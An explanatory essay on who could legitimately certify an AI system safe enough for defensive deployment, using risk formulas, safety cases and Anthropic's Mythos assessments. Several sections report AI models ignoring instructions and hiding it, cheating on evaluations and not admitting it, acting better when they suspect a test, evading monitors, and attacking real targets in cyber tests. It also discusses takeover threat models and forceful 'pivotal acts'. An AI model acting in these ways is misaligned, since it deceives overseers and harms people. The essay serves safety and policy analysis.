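# Who has legitimate authority to certify an AI system safe enough for defensive deployment

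## What is defensive deployment, and what would it mean to certify a system for it?

Defensive deployment is the use of a powerful AI system, believed to be safe, to reduce the risk that other actors' AI causes a catastrophe. Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time. Many researchers worry that these systems could be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend, and that a capable enough misaligned system could do irreversible damage. A developer that built a powerful system without this fault might be able to use it to protect everyone from other developers' misaligned systems. Someone would first have to judge that the system was safe enough to use. If that judgment were wrong, the harm would fall mostly on people who had no part in it, so it matters who makes the judgment and by what right.

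### The deployment problem

Much of the vocabulary comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had joined Anthropic, a frontier developer, by the time of a July 2025 podcast interview with Wiblin. His *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (February 2022) describes what he and his colleague Luke Muehlhauser called the "AI deployment problem": how and when to build and use powerful AI while unsure how safe it is and how close others are to using their own.

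Six months later, Karnofsky (2022) made the problem concrete in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* by imagining a company, Magma, that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. Transformative AI here means AI that could automate more or less everything people do to advance science and technology. Magma has between six months and two years before anybody else is likely to deploy something comparable, and it faces two opposing dangers.

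Action risk is the chance that the deployed system itself causes a catastrophe. Magma might give its system a harmless task, such as making money or curing cancer, without knowing that training had given the system some other goal. The system would then take control from humans once it found a way. Karnofsky thought unrestricted internet access might be enough, since a capable system could exploit security holes, copy itself many times and find people to manipulate.

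Inaction risk is the chance that other actors' AI causes a catastrophe if Magma holds its system back. Others could still deploy the technology first, and a company that goes ahead where Magma would not is quite possibly less careful.

In December 2022, *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compared AI developers to runners crossing a minefield where a single mine can endanger them all. Karnofsky advised developers to hold a system back until it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, then deploy it urgently, two aims that are in tension. In theory, a developer should deploy when the risk of waiting exceeds the risk of deploying, but both risks are hard to quantify. Karnofsky also warned that a developer will find it easy to believe its own systems are safer than everyone else's.

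That bias can distort both sides of the comparison in favour of deployment. A developer that overrates its own care will underestimate action risk, and if it also judges its rivals against that inflated view of itself, it will overestimate inaction risk.

The two risks are also linked. A developer that deploys an impressive system shows its rivals what they could build, and Karnofsky counted such demonstrations among the things that can make incautious actors hurry. A deployment meant to lower inaction risk could therefore raise it. A developer that holds back can still publish evidence of danger, make deals with competitors or press governments to slow everybody down. How much such restraint would achieve depends on why the others are racing. If each would stop provided the rest did, an agreement could lower inaction risk without any deployment. Karnofsky told Wiblin that he rejects this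 view of the other developers. If he is right, a careful developer's restraint would do less to slow the others, and the case for defensive deployment is stronger.

### What a safe system could do about other developers' AI

Karnofsky listed several uses for a system that Magma had good reason to trust. These uses differ in how much the system has to act in the world, and therefore in how much damage it could do if that trust were misplaced.

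Safety research is the defensive use with the least reach outside the developer, because the work can stay in-house. The system would help find better methods for keeping even more powerful systems safe. This lowers action risk for Magma's next system, and it lowers inaction risk too if Magma shares the methods with its competitors. Karnofsky thought a big enough success could all but eliminate action risk. However, a misaligned system would be helping to design the safeguards on its successors.

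A safe system could also look for dangers in AI generally. It might work out in detail how a misaligned system could do harm and build demonstrations that a sceptical government or rival company could examine. This work is meant to persuade, because evidence of a serious threat gives everybody a reason to slow down.

Security work means finding and repairing the software flaws that a misaligned system would otherwise exploit, and protecting a developer's own models from theft. Similar work is already under way. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of cybersecurity risks. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to secure their software. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed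 in June 2026, directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber-defence tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". These programmes guard against all kinds of attackers, most of them human, but the repairs would be much the same if the attacker were an AI.

Monitoring extends further, because the system has to watch other people. Magma could supply companies and governments with tools to detect dangerous behaviour by AI systems or the people using them. Rival developers might even agree to inspect each other's projects using AI systems that report only safety-relevant findings, to protect trade secrets.

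Wide use of safe AI systems can also be a defence, even when the systems perform no specifically defensive task. If safe systems were at work throughout the economy, a misaligned system would have to compete with them for money, influence and allies, and it would find fewer security holes. Karnofsky argued that the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, must be at least as powerful in total as the unsafe ones. The power required would keep changing, and he expected many rounds in which the current safe systems give people time to build stronger ones. Anyone certifying these systems would therefore have to do so repeatedly, and could conclude little about a new system from a sound judgment about its predecessor.

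He also listed advice, such as a plan for international governance that governments might accept, and enforcement, in which a government or multilateral body would use AI to detect violations of agreed rules and stop dangerous projects, perhaps by military means. Karnofsky conceded that enforcement "brings many concerns of its own". It also stretches the meaning of "defensive" somewhat, since shutting down a laboratory in another country is very different from repairing a hospital's software with the hospital's consent, even if both lower the same risk.

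### Why a product fit for sale may be unfit for defence

A company finds bad behaviour in a commercial model and trains it out, then trains again if customers find more. Karnofsky worries that this process may teach a system to hide its bad behaviour until humans can no longer stop it. Good behaviour under supervision is therefore weak evidence of how a system would behave without it. He called this the King Lear problem, after the king who judged his daughters by how they behaved while he still had power over them.

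The weakness matters less when a system drafts letters or answers customers' questions, because that work seldom gives it a chance to do anything drastic. Defensive work does provide such chances, which may include access to hospital and bank networks, a view into rival laboratories or a role in training the next generation of AI. The developer can simulate the decisive case, in which the system has a real chance to seize control, but cannot collect real examples to see how the system behaves.

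Ordinary products get safer partly through accidents. Semafor's August 2026 commentary, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, makes the comparison with aviation, which took decades of new regulation and technical progress to become as safe as it is. The columnist wrote that there was little expectation that anyone could truly certify an AI model as safe, since safety evaluations draw on past mistakes. He added that anyone who fears a permanent loss of control over AI is describing a technology too dangerous to make safe by learning from mistakes. Whether or not one shares that fear, it implies a different standard from the one for ordinary products, because a permanent loss of control can't be undone the way a faulty product can be recalled.

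NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) provides some evidence that the gap is real. It reports that AI agents from several companies hacked into other firms in the months before September 2026. None of these incidents was a catastrophe. But defending a network takes nearly the same skill as breaking into one, so nobody can make a system safe for security work simply by leaving that skill out.

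In other respects defensive deployment is the easier case. A system on general sale has to withstand millions of strangers, some of whom want help with crimes. A developer that uses a system only for safety research can keep it off the internet, restrict it to a few trained staff, record everything it does and have other AI systems check its work. Karnofsky also suggested using systems with limited abilities, such as ones that do not plan many steps ahead. "Safe enough" therefore means very little unless the use is specified, since a system fit for research in a sealed laboratory might be unfit for sale, and one fit for sale might be unfit to guard a country's networks.

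### Four acts inside one word

Suppose a developer wants its system to find and repair security flaws in the software of a country's hospitals. People have to do four separate things, some before the work begins and some after, and people loosely call all four "certifying" the system.

The first step is *testing*, in which somebody puts the system through trials and records what it does. According to the International Organization for Standardization's glossary page *conformity assessment*, testing helps determine "one or more characteristics" of an object. For example, testers might find that the system switched off a monitoring tool in two of a thousand simulated hospitals, but a test can't establish whether two is too many.

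*Judging the results sufficient* is certification in the proper sense, a formal judgment by a named body that a given system is safe enough for a given use. ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product or system meets specific requirements, so those requirements must exist first. For the hospitals, somebody would first have to decide how many disabled monitors are tolerable, and in what conditions. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes technical standards, cautions that a statement that something meets requirements does not in itself carry any legal guarantee.

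The international standards vocabulary also calls a first party's statement a declaration and a third party's a certification, according to the *Attestation* page of the European data project Gaia-X. By that usage, "self-certification" is a contradiction in terms. People still commonly use the term for certification by the organisation that built the system, which gives a developer's own verdict some of the credibility of an independent one.

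*Authorising* a system means permitting a given act with it. The hospitals could refuse to admit a certified system, or the law could forbid it. A government could also let an uncertified system in because it thought the danger of waiting was worse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *security authorization to operate* as a senior federal official's decision to let an information system run and "to explicitly accept the risk" to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation. An earlier NIST definition covered only risk to the agency and individuals. Under the wider definition, the official accepts risks to people well outside the agency. Anyone who authorises a defensive deployment does the same, but the risks also extend beyond the nation.

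*Answering for the outcome* means taking responsibility for what the system does once it is deployed. In NIST's older text, this responsibility comes with the decision, because a manager who accredits a system accepts the associated risk. However, the person who accepts a risk on paper may not be the one harmed. If the repairs went wrong, the official might lose a post and the developer might pay compensation, while patients could lose their lives. In a global catastrophe, there might be no court left to award compensation, so a promise to answer afterwards would be worth little.

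Public bodies already perform some of these acts without the others. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025, tested 16 models in its first year. It said that its tests were not "government safety certificates", that it never endorsed a model's safety and that the companies were ultimately responsible. Its 2024 paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the science was too young to support confident assurances that a system is safe. The US government exercised something like the power to authorise systems without publicly certifying them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control order and a two-week restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, in a period when officials had published no criteria.

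### Who could certify, and who may

The developer knows its system better than anyone but has the most to gain from a favourable verdict. An outside auditor isn't judging its own design work, but it sees only what the developer or the law lets it see. A national regulator could legally enforce its judgment, but only within its jurisdiction. A safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has relevant expertise but usually no power to forbid a release. An international body, such as the agency Karnofsky imagined tracking dangerous projects, could represent more of the people at risk, but governments have not yet created one with that power.

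As of early December 2026, none of them holds a general mandate to certify AI systems as safe enough for defensive deployment. Executive Order 14409 comes nearest in the United States. It provides for a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under its terms, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. In June 2026, the month of the order, a former White House staffer argued in *What Should Be Done* that the arrangement still amounted to compulsory licensing, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to show. Even on that reading, a developer obtains permission to release a model, not certification for any defensive use.

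The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely. The companies promised to hire outside auditors, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the auditors will assess whether a company's controls and monitoring work as intended. That is a narrower question than whether a system is fit for a particular use. NDTV Profit found no penalties in the accord and nothing about who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. In December, the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

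California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify developers' claims, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment. Officials can therefore discover that a company has misdescribed its safeguards, but the law leaves the company to judge whether accurately described safeguards are good enough for a defensive deployment.

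## What would a certifier have to judge, and can the evidence support the judgment?

Karnofsky's rule is that a developer should deploy when waiting is riskier than deploying. Writing the rule as a formula shows which numbers a certifier would need and how much an error in each would change the decision.

### The break-even risk

Let r₀ be the chance that rivals' AI causes a catastrophe if the developer holds its system back. Let r₁ be that chance if the developer deploys and its own system does no catastrophic harm. Let p be the chance that the system itself causes a catastrophe.

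After deployment, the world escapes only if the system does no such harm and rivals' AI does none either. The chance of that is (1 − p)(1 − r₁). Without deployment, the chance of escape is 1 − r₀. Deployment therefore lowers total risk only if (1 − p)(1 − r₁) is greater than 1 − r₀, which is the same as

p < 1 − (1 − r₀)/(1 − r₁).

Suppose rivals have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the developer doesn't deploy its system and a 6% chance if it does. The break-even value of p is then 1 − 0.90/0.94, or about 4.3%. Under this rule, the developer should deploy a system with a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and hold back one with a 5% chance.

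Karnofsky warned that each developer will be biased towards its own system, and this bias can substantially raise the break-even it calculates from the formula. A developer that puts r₀ at 15% when it is 10% will calculate a break-even of 9.6%, more than twice the correct figure. If it instead overestimates its system's benefits and puts r₁ at 3%, it will get 7.2%. So a developer could measure its own system's risk perfectly and still deploy wrongly because it overestimates the danger from its rivals or the benefits of its plan. If an impressive deployment adds more risk by making rivals hurry than it removes by protecting people, r₁ is higher than r₀. The break-even is then below zero, and deploying even a perfectly safe system would make things worse.

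### What a safety test adds

Nobody can measure p directly. A developer starts with a rough estimate of how often systems built this way are misaligned, then tests its own. Suppose 10% of such systems are misaligned, every misaligned system causes a catastrophe if the developer deploys it, and aligned systems never cause one and always pass the test.

Out of a thousand such systems, 100 are misaligned. If a test misses 20% of those, 20 misaligned systems pass along with all 900 sound ones, so p is 20 out of 920, or about 2.2%, and the developer should deploy. If the test misses 60%, p is 60 out of 960, or about 6.3%, which is too high.

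| Share of misaligned systems the test misses | p after a pass | Total risk with deployment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2% | 8.0% | Deploy |
| 40% | 4.3% | 10.0% | Break-even |
| 60% | 6.3% | 11.9% | Hold back |
| No test | 10.0% | 15.4% | Hold back |

A pass on the weaker test cuts p by more than a third, which is evidence of safety, but not enough.

These results depend on the assumptions, and the shakiest is probably the share of systems that are misaligned to begin with. If the share is 20%, the better test leaves p at 4.8% and the developer should hold back. If it is 5%, even the weaker test leaves p at only 3.1% and the developer should deploy. Two people who accept the same test result could therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about that share.

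Perhaps only half of misaligned systems would cause a catastrophe. That would halve p, and the weaker test would then be good enough. But a system with no hidden aims could still do great harm by mistake or if stolen, which adds to p.

Real tests also raise false alarms. If the better test failed half of all sound systems, 20 of the 470 that passed would be misaligned, and p would be back at the break-even of 4.3%. p depends on how much more likely a sound system is to pass than a misaligned one, and in this example it has to be more than two and a half times as likely for p to fall below break-even. False alarms also do harm, because each one keeps a useful system out of use while rivals' risk stays at 10%.

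The example also assumes that the developer tests only once. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger describes a developer that keeps working on a model until it passes, then releases that version. Every model released this way will have passed, so the pass is much weaker evidence of alignment. Suppose retraining leaves a bad system bad but gives it a fresh 20% chance of passing. By the third attempt, 49% of bad systems will have passed, and the better test no longer justifies deployment.

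### What a safety case contains

In practice a certifier wouldn't receive a figure for p. It would more likely receive a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe what one for a frontier system would need:

- a scope, which covers the system, its safeguards, who has access and the conditions under which the argument holds;
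- objectives, meaning the level of safety that the developer has to show;
- arguments that the system meets those objectives;
- evidence for each step, such as test results and outside experts' reports.

The certifier should presume that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. Listing the tests the system passed isn't sufficient, because the developer has to explain why passing them makes a catastrophe unlikely enough.

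Buhl and colleagues offer an illustrative objective under which a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The break-even of 4.3% is more than 400,000 times as high, and for a much worse event. The gap arises because the illustrative objective limits the risk from a system regardless of what anyone else is doing, while the break-even rises as rivals become more dangerous. A system could fail the first standard by a huge margin and comfortably meet the second, so a certifier has to know which one applies before reviewing the evidence.

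Buhl and colleagues report that some critics think safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments that a system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

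Inability is the easiest of these to test, but defensive systems mostly can't rely on it because they need dangerous skills to do their work. Control suits a system doing research in a sealed laboratory, but it weakens as the system starts to act on other people's networks, where the developer controls less. That leaves trustworthiness, which is hard to establish from behaviour alone.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that handing safety research to AI agents could produce "catastrophically misleading" safety cases, which could lead researchers to believe a badly misaligned system is safe. According to the paper, this could happen even if none of the agents were trying to sabotage the work.

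### Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's pilot report was the first serious attempt at a safety case about misalignment. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the pilot, the analysis took six months, which is as long as the shortest lead Karnofsky gave his imaginary company. It involved hundreds of people and covered nine routes to catastrophe in 60 pages. An internal team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed it. Anthropic reported that both endorsed its risk estimate but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

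Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) applied the approach to Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected outsiders could use. Anthropic judged the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" after assessing whether the model would attempt something seriously harmful and, if so, whether it would succeed.

On the first question, Anthropic relied on its experience with earlier models, its monitoring of training, an alignment audit and records of its own staff using the model for real work. It found no sign of a hidden, consistent goal, but it did find that when the model met an obstacle, it occasionally tried to finish the job by ignoring instructions and taking steps with potentially damaging side effects. In fewer than 0.0002% of its responses, the model was dishonest about this behavior or made it harder to notice. Anthropic concluded with "moderate confidence" that the model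 would not attempt any of the six kinds of serious harm it considered.

On the second question, Anthropic relied mainly on automated monitors that check much of the model's work inside the company, and researchers read around 50 suspicious cases a week. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitors, which caught almost none of the attacks that used the best human strategy. Anthropic thought the model was unlikely to find such weaknesses without help.

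A certifier's first difficulty is that "very low" might mean one chance in a thousand or one in fifty, and nobody can compare it with a break-even of 4.3% without knowing which.

The second is how the verdict was put together. Anthropic graded the factors that reduce each kind of risk, and in its summary it rated none of them above "moderate". Several moderate safeguards can together make a risk very low, but only if they tend to fail separately. Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred if they are independent, and up to one time in ten if their failures share a cause. Anthropic's audit and monitors do share one, because Anthropic trusted both partly on the finding that the model had seemed poor at hiding what it was doing. If that finding was wrong, both safeguards are weaker than they look.

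The verdict also covers only the model's use inside Anthropic, and it leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. So even if it is correct, it doesn't certify the model for defending a hospital.

Anthropic was candid about its own errors. In about 8% of one kind of training episode, a technical fault let the software that scored the model see the model's private reasoning, which might have taught the model to be less open in that reasoning. Anthropic wrote that the standard of rigour that allowed such errors would be insufficient for more capable models. It also admitted that it had not known how risky the model was when it first used it internally. Testing had not revealed the most worrying early behaviour, which came to light in real use.

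Anthropic has a partial answer to nostalgebraist's objection. It does not train its models against its final audits and monitors, so these serve as something like an unseen exam. But their results still influence later training indirectly.

Another disputed argument is that if a model's predecessors had harboured dangerous goals, somebody would have noticed by now. *Claude Mythos the System Card*, a commentary on the model's release documents, objects to this type of reasoning, especially when applied to Mythos. Anthropic itself gave the argument less weight than before because the jump in ability from the previous model was unusually large.

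METR was more critical of a related document, the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not Mythos Preview. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of its objections was that Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it poor evidence about overall risk. A reader couldn't tell from Anthropic's argument whether the risk was high or low, and a certifier would have to refuse on that ground alone.

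By November 2026 Anthropic was rating the misalignment risk of a later model, Mythos 5.2, as "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agreed, but wrote that such assessments remain a matter of "vibes". The company gathers a lot of data, he wrote, and then decides whether the new model has crossed a line. He added that the decisions are usually good. This process may be enough for a company managing its own product, but it's a weak basis for a certificate because outsiders can't check a judgment whose steps aren't written down.

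### How often do audits miss?

The most important number in the example was the share of misaligned systems that a test fails to catch. Anthropic has some data on this because its researchers sometimes build faulty models on purpose and check whether the audit finds the fault.

In one exercise, an automated auditor working alone identified the planted behaviour 7 times out of 10. In another, a person working with an automated auditor found all three saboteurs among five models, with no false accusations. But in the most recent exercise, the audit missed the faulty model, although Anthropic's monitors detected its harmful behaviour.

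If audits missed 30% of misaligned systems, p in the example would be about 3.2%, low enough to deploy. But three misses in ten trials are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, a range that includes the break-even rate of 40%. The faults in these trials were also planted. The ten-trial exercise used a much older model, and only one of the major exercises used a fault that researchers had worked hard to make difficult to find. Nobody knows whether faults that arise by accident in a far more capable system would be easier or harder to find.

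### Models that suspect a test

These miss rates also hold only if a model behaves in a test as it would anywhere else. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently and found that it never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, which the institute called encouraging. It also found that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when prompted, and cautioned that this could undermine the results.

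Models seem increasingly aware of being tested. Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that they regard a situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three slightly earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. *Gemini 4 Argon* (thezvi) reports much higher test awareness in Google's new model and mixed evidence about its effect.

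The better test described earlier misses 20% of misaligned systems. If a quarter of those systems recognise the test and behave perfectly throughout, it misses all of that quarter and a fifth of the rest. Its miss rate then rises to 40%, which is enough to bring it down to break-even.

In response, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness and ran the audits again. Some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic also relies on records of real work, where there is no test for the model to notice. These records are better evidence of how the model ordinarily behaves, but they don't solve the King Lear problem, because ordinary work seldom gives a system the chance to do anything drastic.

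Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave a later model, Mythos 5, a security exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation at AISI. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model seems to believe nothing is real.

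Good behavior deserves less credit when a model believes it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is improved training or awareness of being tested. If it is training, p has fallen, but if it is awareness, p may be unchanged and the tests have become less useful.

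### Watching the system in use

A developer that can't establish beforehand whether a system is safe can monitor it while it works and step in if something goes wrong. This control argument depends on monitors being able to follow what the system is doing. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might degrade. That December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

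Much monitoring consists of reading a model's written reasoning, which helps less if the model can solve problems without writing it out. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI study, the best earlier models could solve mathematics problems without written working if the problems would take a strong student about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40 minutes. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at controlling what they wrote when told to, and they got past a simulated monitor more often. Some behaved differently depending on whether they were being monitored.

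AISI still considers monitoring useful, but its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

A certifier can't rely much on a system's own account of its behavior. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes AISI tests of five leading models, each run 475 times. All five cheated at some point. When asked, they said what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI did not think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but it warned that cheating is especially dangerous in work whose success is hard to verify. Its examples, AI safety and security research, are two of the main defensive uses.

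A control argument can therefore become outdated while the certificate is still in force. Buhl and colleagues' example safety case allows for this by expiring once the system has improved by more than a stated margin.

As of December 2026, the evidence can justify rejecting a system more easily than approving one. A certifier could reasonably refuse a model that attacked strangers in a test. It could perhaps approve a well-guarded system for research inside a laboratory, where further barriers would remain if the system proved untrustworthy. For a system with wide access to other people's networks, no published method can show that p is 2% rather than 6%, and the decision in the worked example depends on that difference.

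### Who knows what

Even with better tests, the whole judgment would not belong naturally to any one expert, because its inputs come from different places.

The developer knows most about the system's own risk because it has the training records, the records of internal incidents and the unedited reports. Anthropic, for example, removed some passages from the public version of its Mythos Preview assessment to protect security and commercial secrets, and showed the full text only to its own staff and some outside reviewers. But Anthropic was still surprised by its own model's behaviour, which suggests that even the developer can know too little to judge the risk.

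The risk from rivals is a separate question, which depends on how close other projects are to a dangerous system, how careful they are and how they would react to a deployment. Developers and governments keep much of this secret, so intelligence services may know the most about it. They would still have to turn what they know into a probability, and informed people differ widely about how dangerous AI development is. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast as they can. Until this year, he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. His figure covers all developers together, so it isn't r₀ itself. But if r₀ were 50%, and deployment reduced it by the same proportion as in the example, to 30%, the break-even would rise from 4.3% to about 29%, so a very pessimistic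 view of rivals can justify deploying a system that almost anyone would call reckless.

r₁ depends on both what the system can do and how rivals will respond to it. The developer and the intelligence service would therefore have to share secrets to estimate it even roughly.

How much risk is acceptable is a value judgment that expertise cannot settle. Under the formula, the developer chooses whichever course has the lower total, so a catastrophe it causes counts as no worse than one it fails to prevent. Many people would reject this. If a catastrophe caused by the deployed system counts as twice as bad, the break-even falls from 4.3% to about 2.1%. The better test left p at 2.2%, so the decision changes from deploying to holding back, though no fact about the system or its rivals has changed. An engineer at the company and a patient in one of the hospitals could agree on every probability,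 make no technical mistake, and still disagree about whether to deploy.

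## What would a certificate permit its holder to do to others?

In the running example, the hospitals wanted their software repaired. Suppose instead that one refuses, and that the developer holds a certificate stating that its system is safe enough to repair hospital networks. The certificate describes the system but gives the developer no right to enter the hospital's network, just as a roadworthiness certificate gives a driver no right to cross a neighbour's garden. Even if the hospital refuses for a bad reason, the developer needs its consent or an order from somebody with the power to overrule the hospital.

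The break-even formula can't justify that permission, because it counts only catastrophes. It even favours more forceful acts. In the earlier example, the defensive work cut rivals' risk from 10% to 6%, and the break-even was 4.3%. If the developer disabled every rival project instead, rivals' risk would fall to zero and the break-even would rise to 10%. A system with p at 6.3%, which had passed only the weaker test, would then be safe enough to attack other laboratories but not to repair hospitals. In practice p would probably be higher for the attack, since the system would need more access and freedom. But anyone who finds the result absurd even with p unchanged is relying on the laboratories' lack of consent to the attack, which the formula leaves out.

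### How far defensive acts reach

| Defensive act | People it affects without their agreement | Permission it needs besides a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the developer's own systems | Nobody directly, though everyone bears the action risk | The developer's own decision, within the law |
| Securing willing partners' systems | The partners' customers, patients and neighbours | The partners' informed consent, and that of any regulator they answer to |
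| Publishing fixes for everyone | Users who can't install the fix quickly | Usually none in law, but the software's maker needs time to prepare |
| Monitoring other developers | Developers that refuse inspection, and their staff and customers | The developer's agreement or a legal power to inspect; abroad, the other state's agreement |
| Disabling other developers' projects | The projects' owners, staff, users and governments | A legal order at home; abroad, the other state's consent, Security Council authority or a valid claim of self-defence |

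Consent usually covers less than it appears to. A hospital can admit the system to its own network, but it can't consent for a clinic that shares its patient records. The hospital also has to know what it is agreeing to, so the developer would have to show it the relevant parts of the safety case, including the conditions under which the certificate lapses. Even work that never leaves the developer's building exposes outsiders to some action risk, and whether anyone may accept that risk for them is a question of legitimacy.

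Publishing a fix for a software flaw also shows attackers where the flaw was. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, points out that operators of critical infrastructure can leave software unrepaired for years or decades. Some can't interrupt their service, and others depend on software whose maker has gone out of business. Publication could leave these operators worse off. The usual precaution is to tell the software's maker privately and give it time to prepare a repair. An AI developer that lost patience and had its system install the fix on strangers' machines would be breaking into them, even if every repair worked.

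Monitoring another developer can be inspection or espionage, depending on whether that developer agreed to it. Hendrycks and colleagues, like Karnofsky, suggest AI inspectors that report only a limited set of findings. The permission would therefore have to cover both what the system may look at and what it may report.

A company that disables a competitor's data centre commits a crime in most countries, however well its AI system behaves. A government has lawful ways to stop a project on its own territory. In 2026, the United States used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's models for nineteen days, and it needed no AI system to do it. Projects abroad are much harder to stop lawfully, and they are the ones some people have most wanted a safe AI system to deal with.

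### The case for a pivotal act

In this debate, a "pivotal act" is a single act that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that somebody would have to carry one out. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's.

Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, because the chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving. If the leader held back, or built only a system too weak to be dangerous, the others would carry on. He concluded that the leader would have to use a powerful system to stop them. His usual example was burning all GPUs, the chips that train AI. He said he did not advocate this, and offered it as a mild overestimate of how powerful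 the act would have to be.

He also argued that there are no weak pivotal acts. Any system able to stop every other project could also do enormous harm, so its builders couldn't make it safe by keeping it weak. They would have to rely on a design that they actively maintain, as engineers do with a nuclear reactor. They also couldn't practise, because people would notice a failed attempt to burn all GPUs. A certifier therefore couldn't argue that the system was too weak to do enormous harm, and would have no record of it doing the job.

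Yudkowsky would accept such a system if it performed the task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set a much stricter limit, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. The two standards differ mostly because the men expected different things to happen if nobody went ahead. Yudkowsky thought that without a pivotal act somebody would almost certainly kill everyone, which puts r₀ near 100%. If the act would work, the break-even is then near 100% too. A certifier who shared his view of rivals would approve almost any system that had a chance of succeeding, so its certificate would provide very little information about the system.

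### Critch's objections and the replies

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had already objected to this kind of plan in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022). He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe system. But he denied that the first developer to succeed should therefore shut down the rest by force. He argued that well before succeeding, that developer would probably have surprising abilities to show influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology.

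Several of his objections concern the years before the act. A company that plans to sabotage its competitors has to hire people who will tolerate the plan, and he expected such people to distrust other institutions and eventually one another. Staff leave and the plan gets out. Competitors then fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they race harder and take more risks. Once the company has a powerful system, it feels pressure to act before anybody can stop it. If several companies have such plans and each trusts its own judgment, the one that most overrates its system is likely to act first, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

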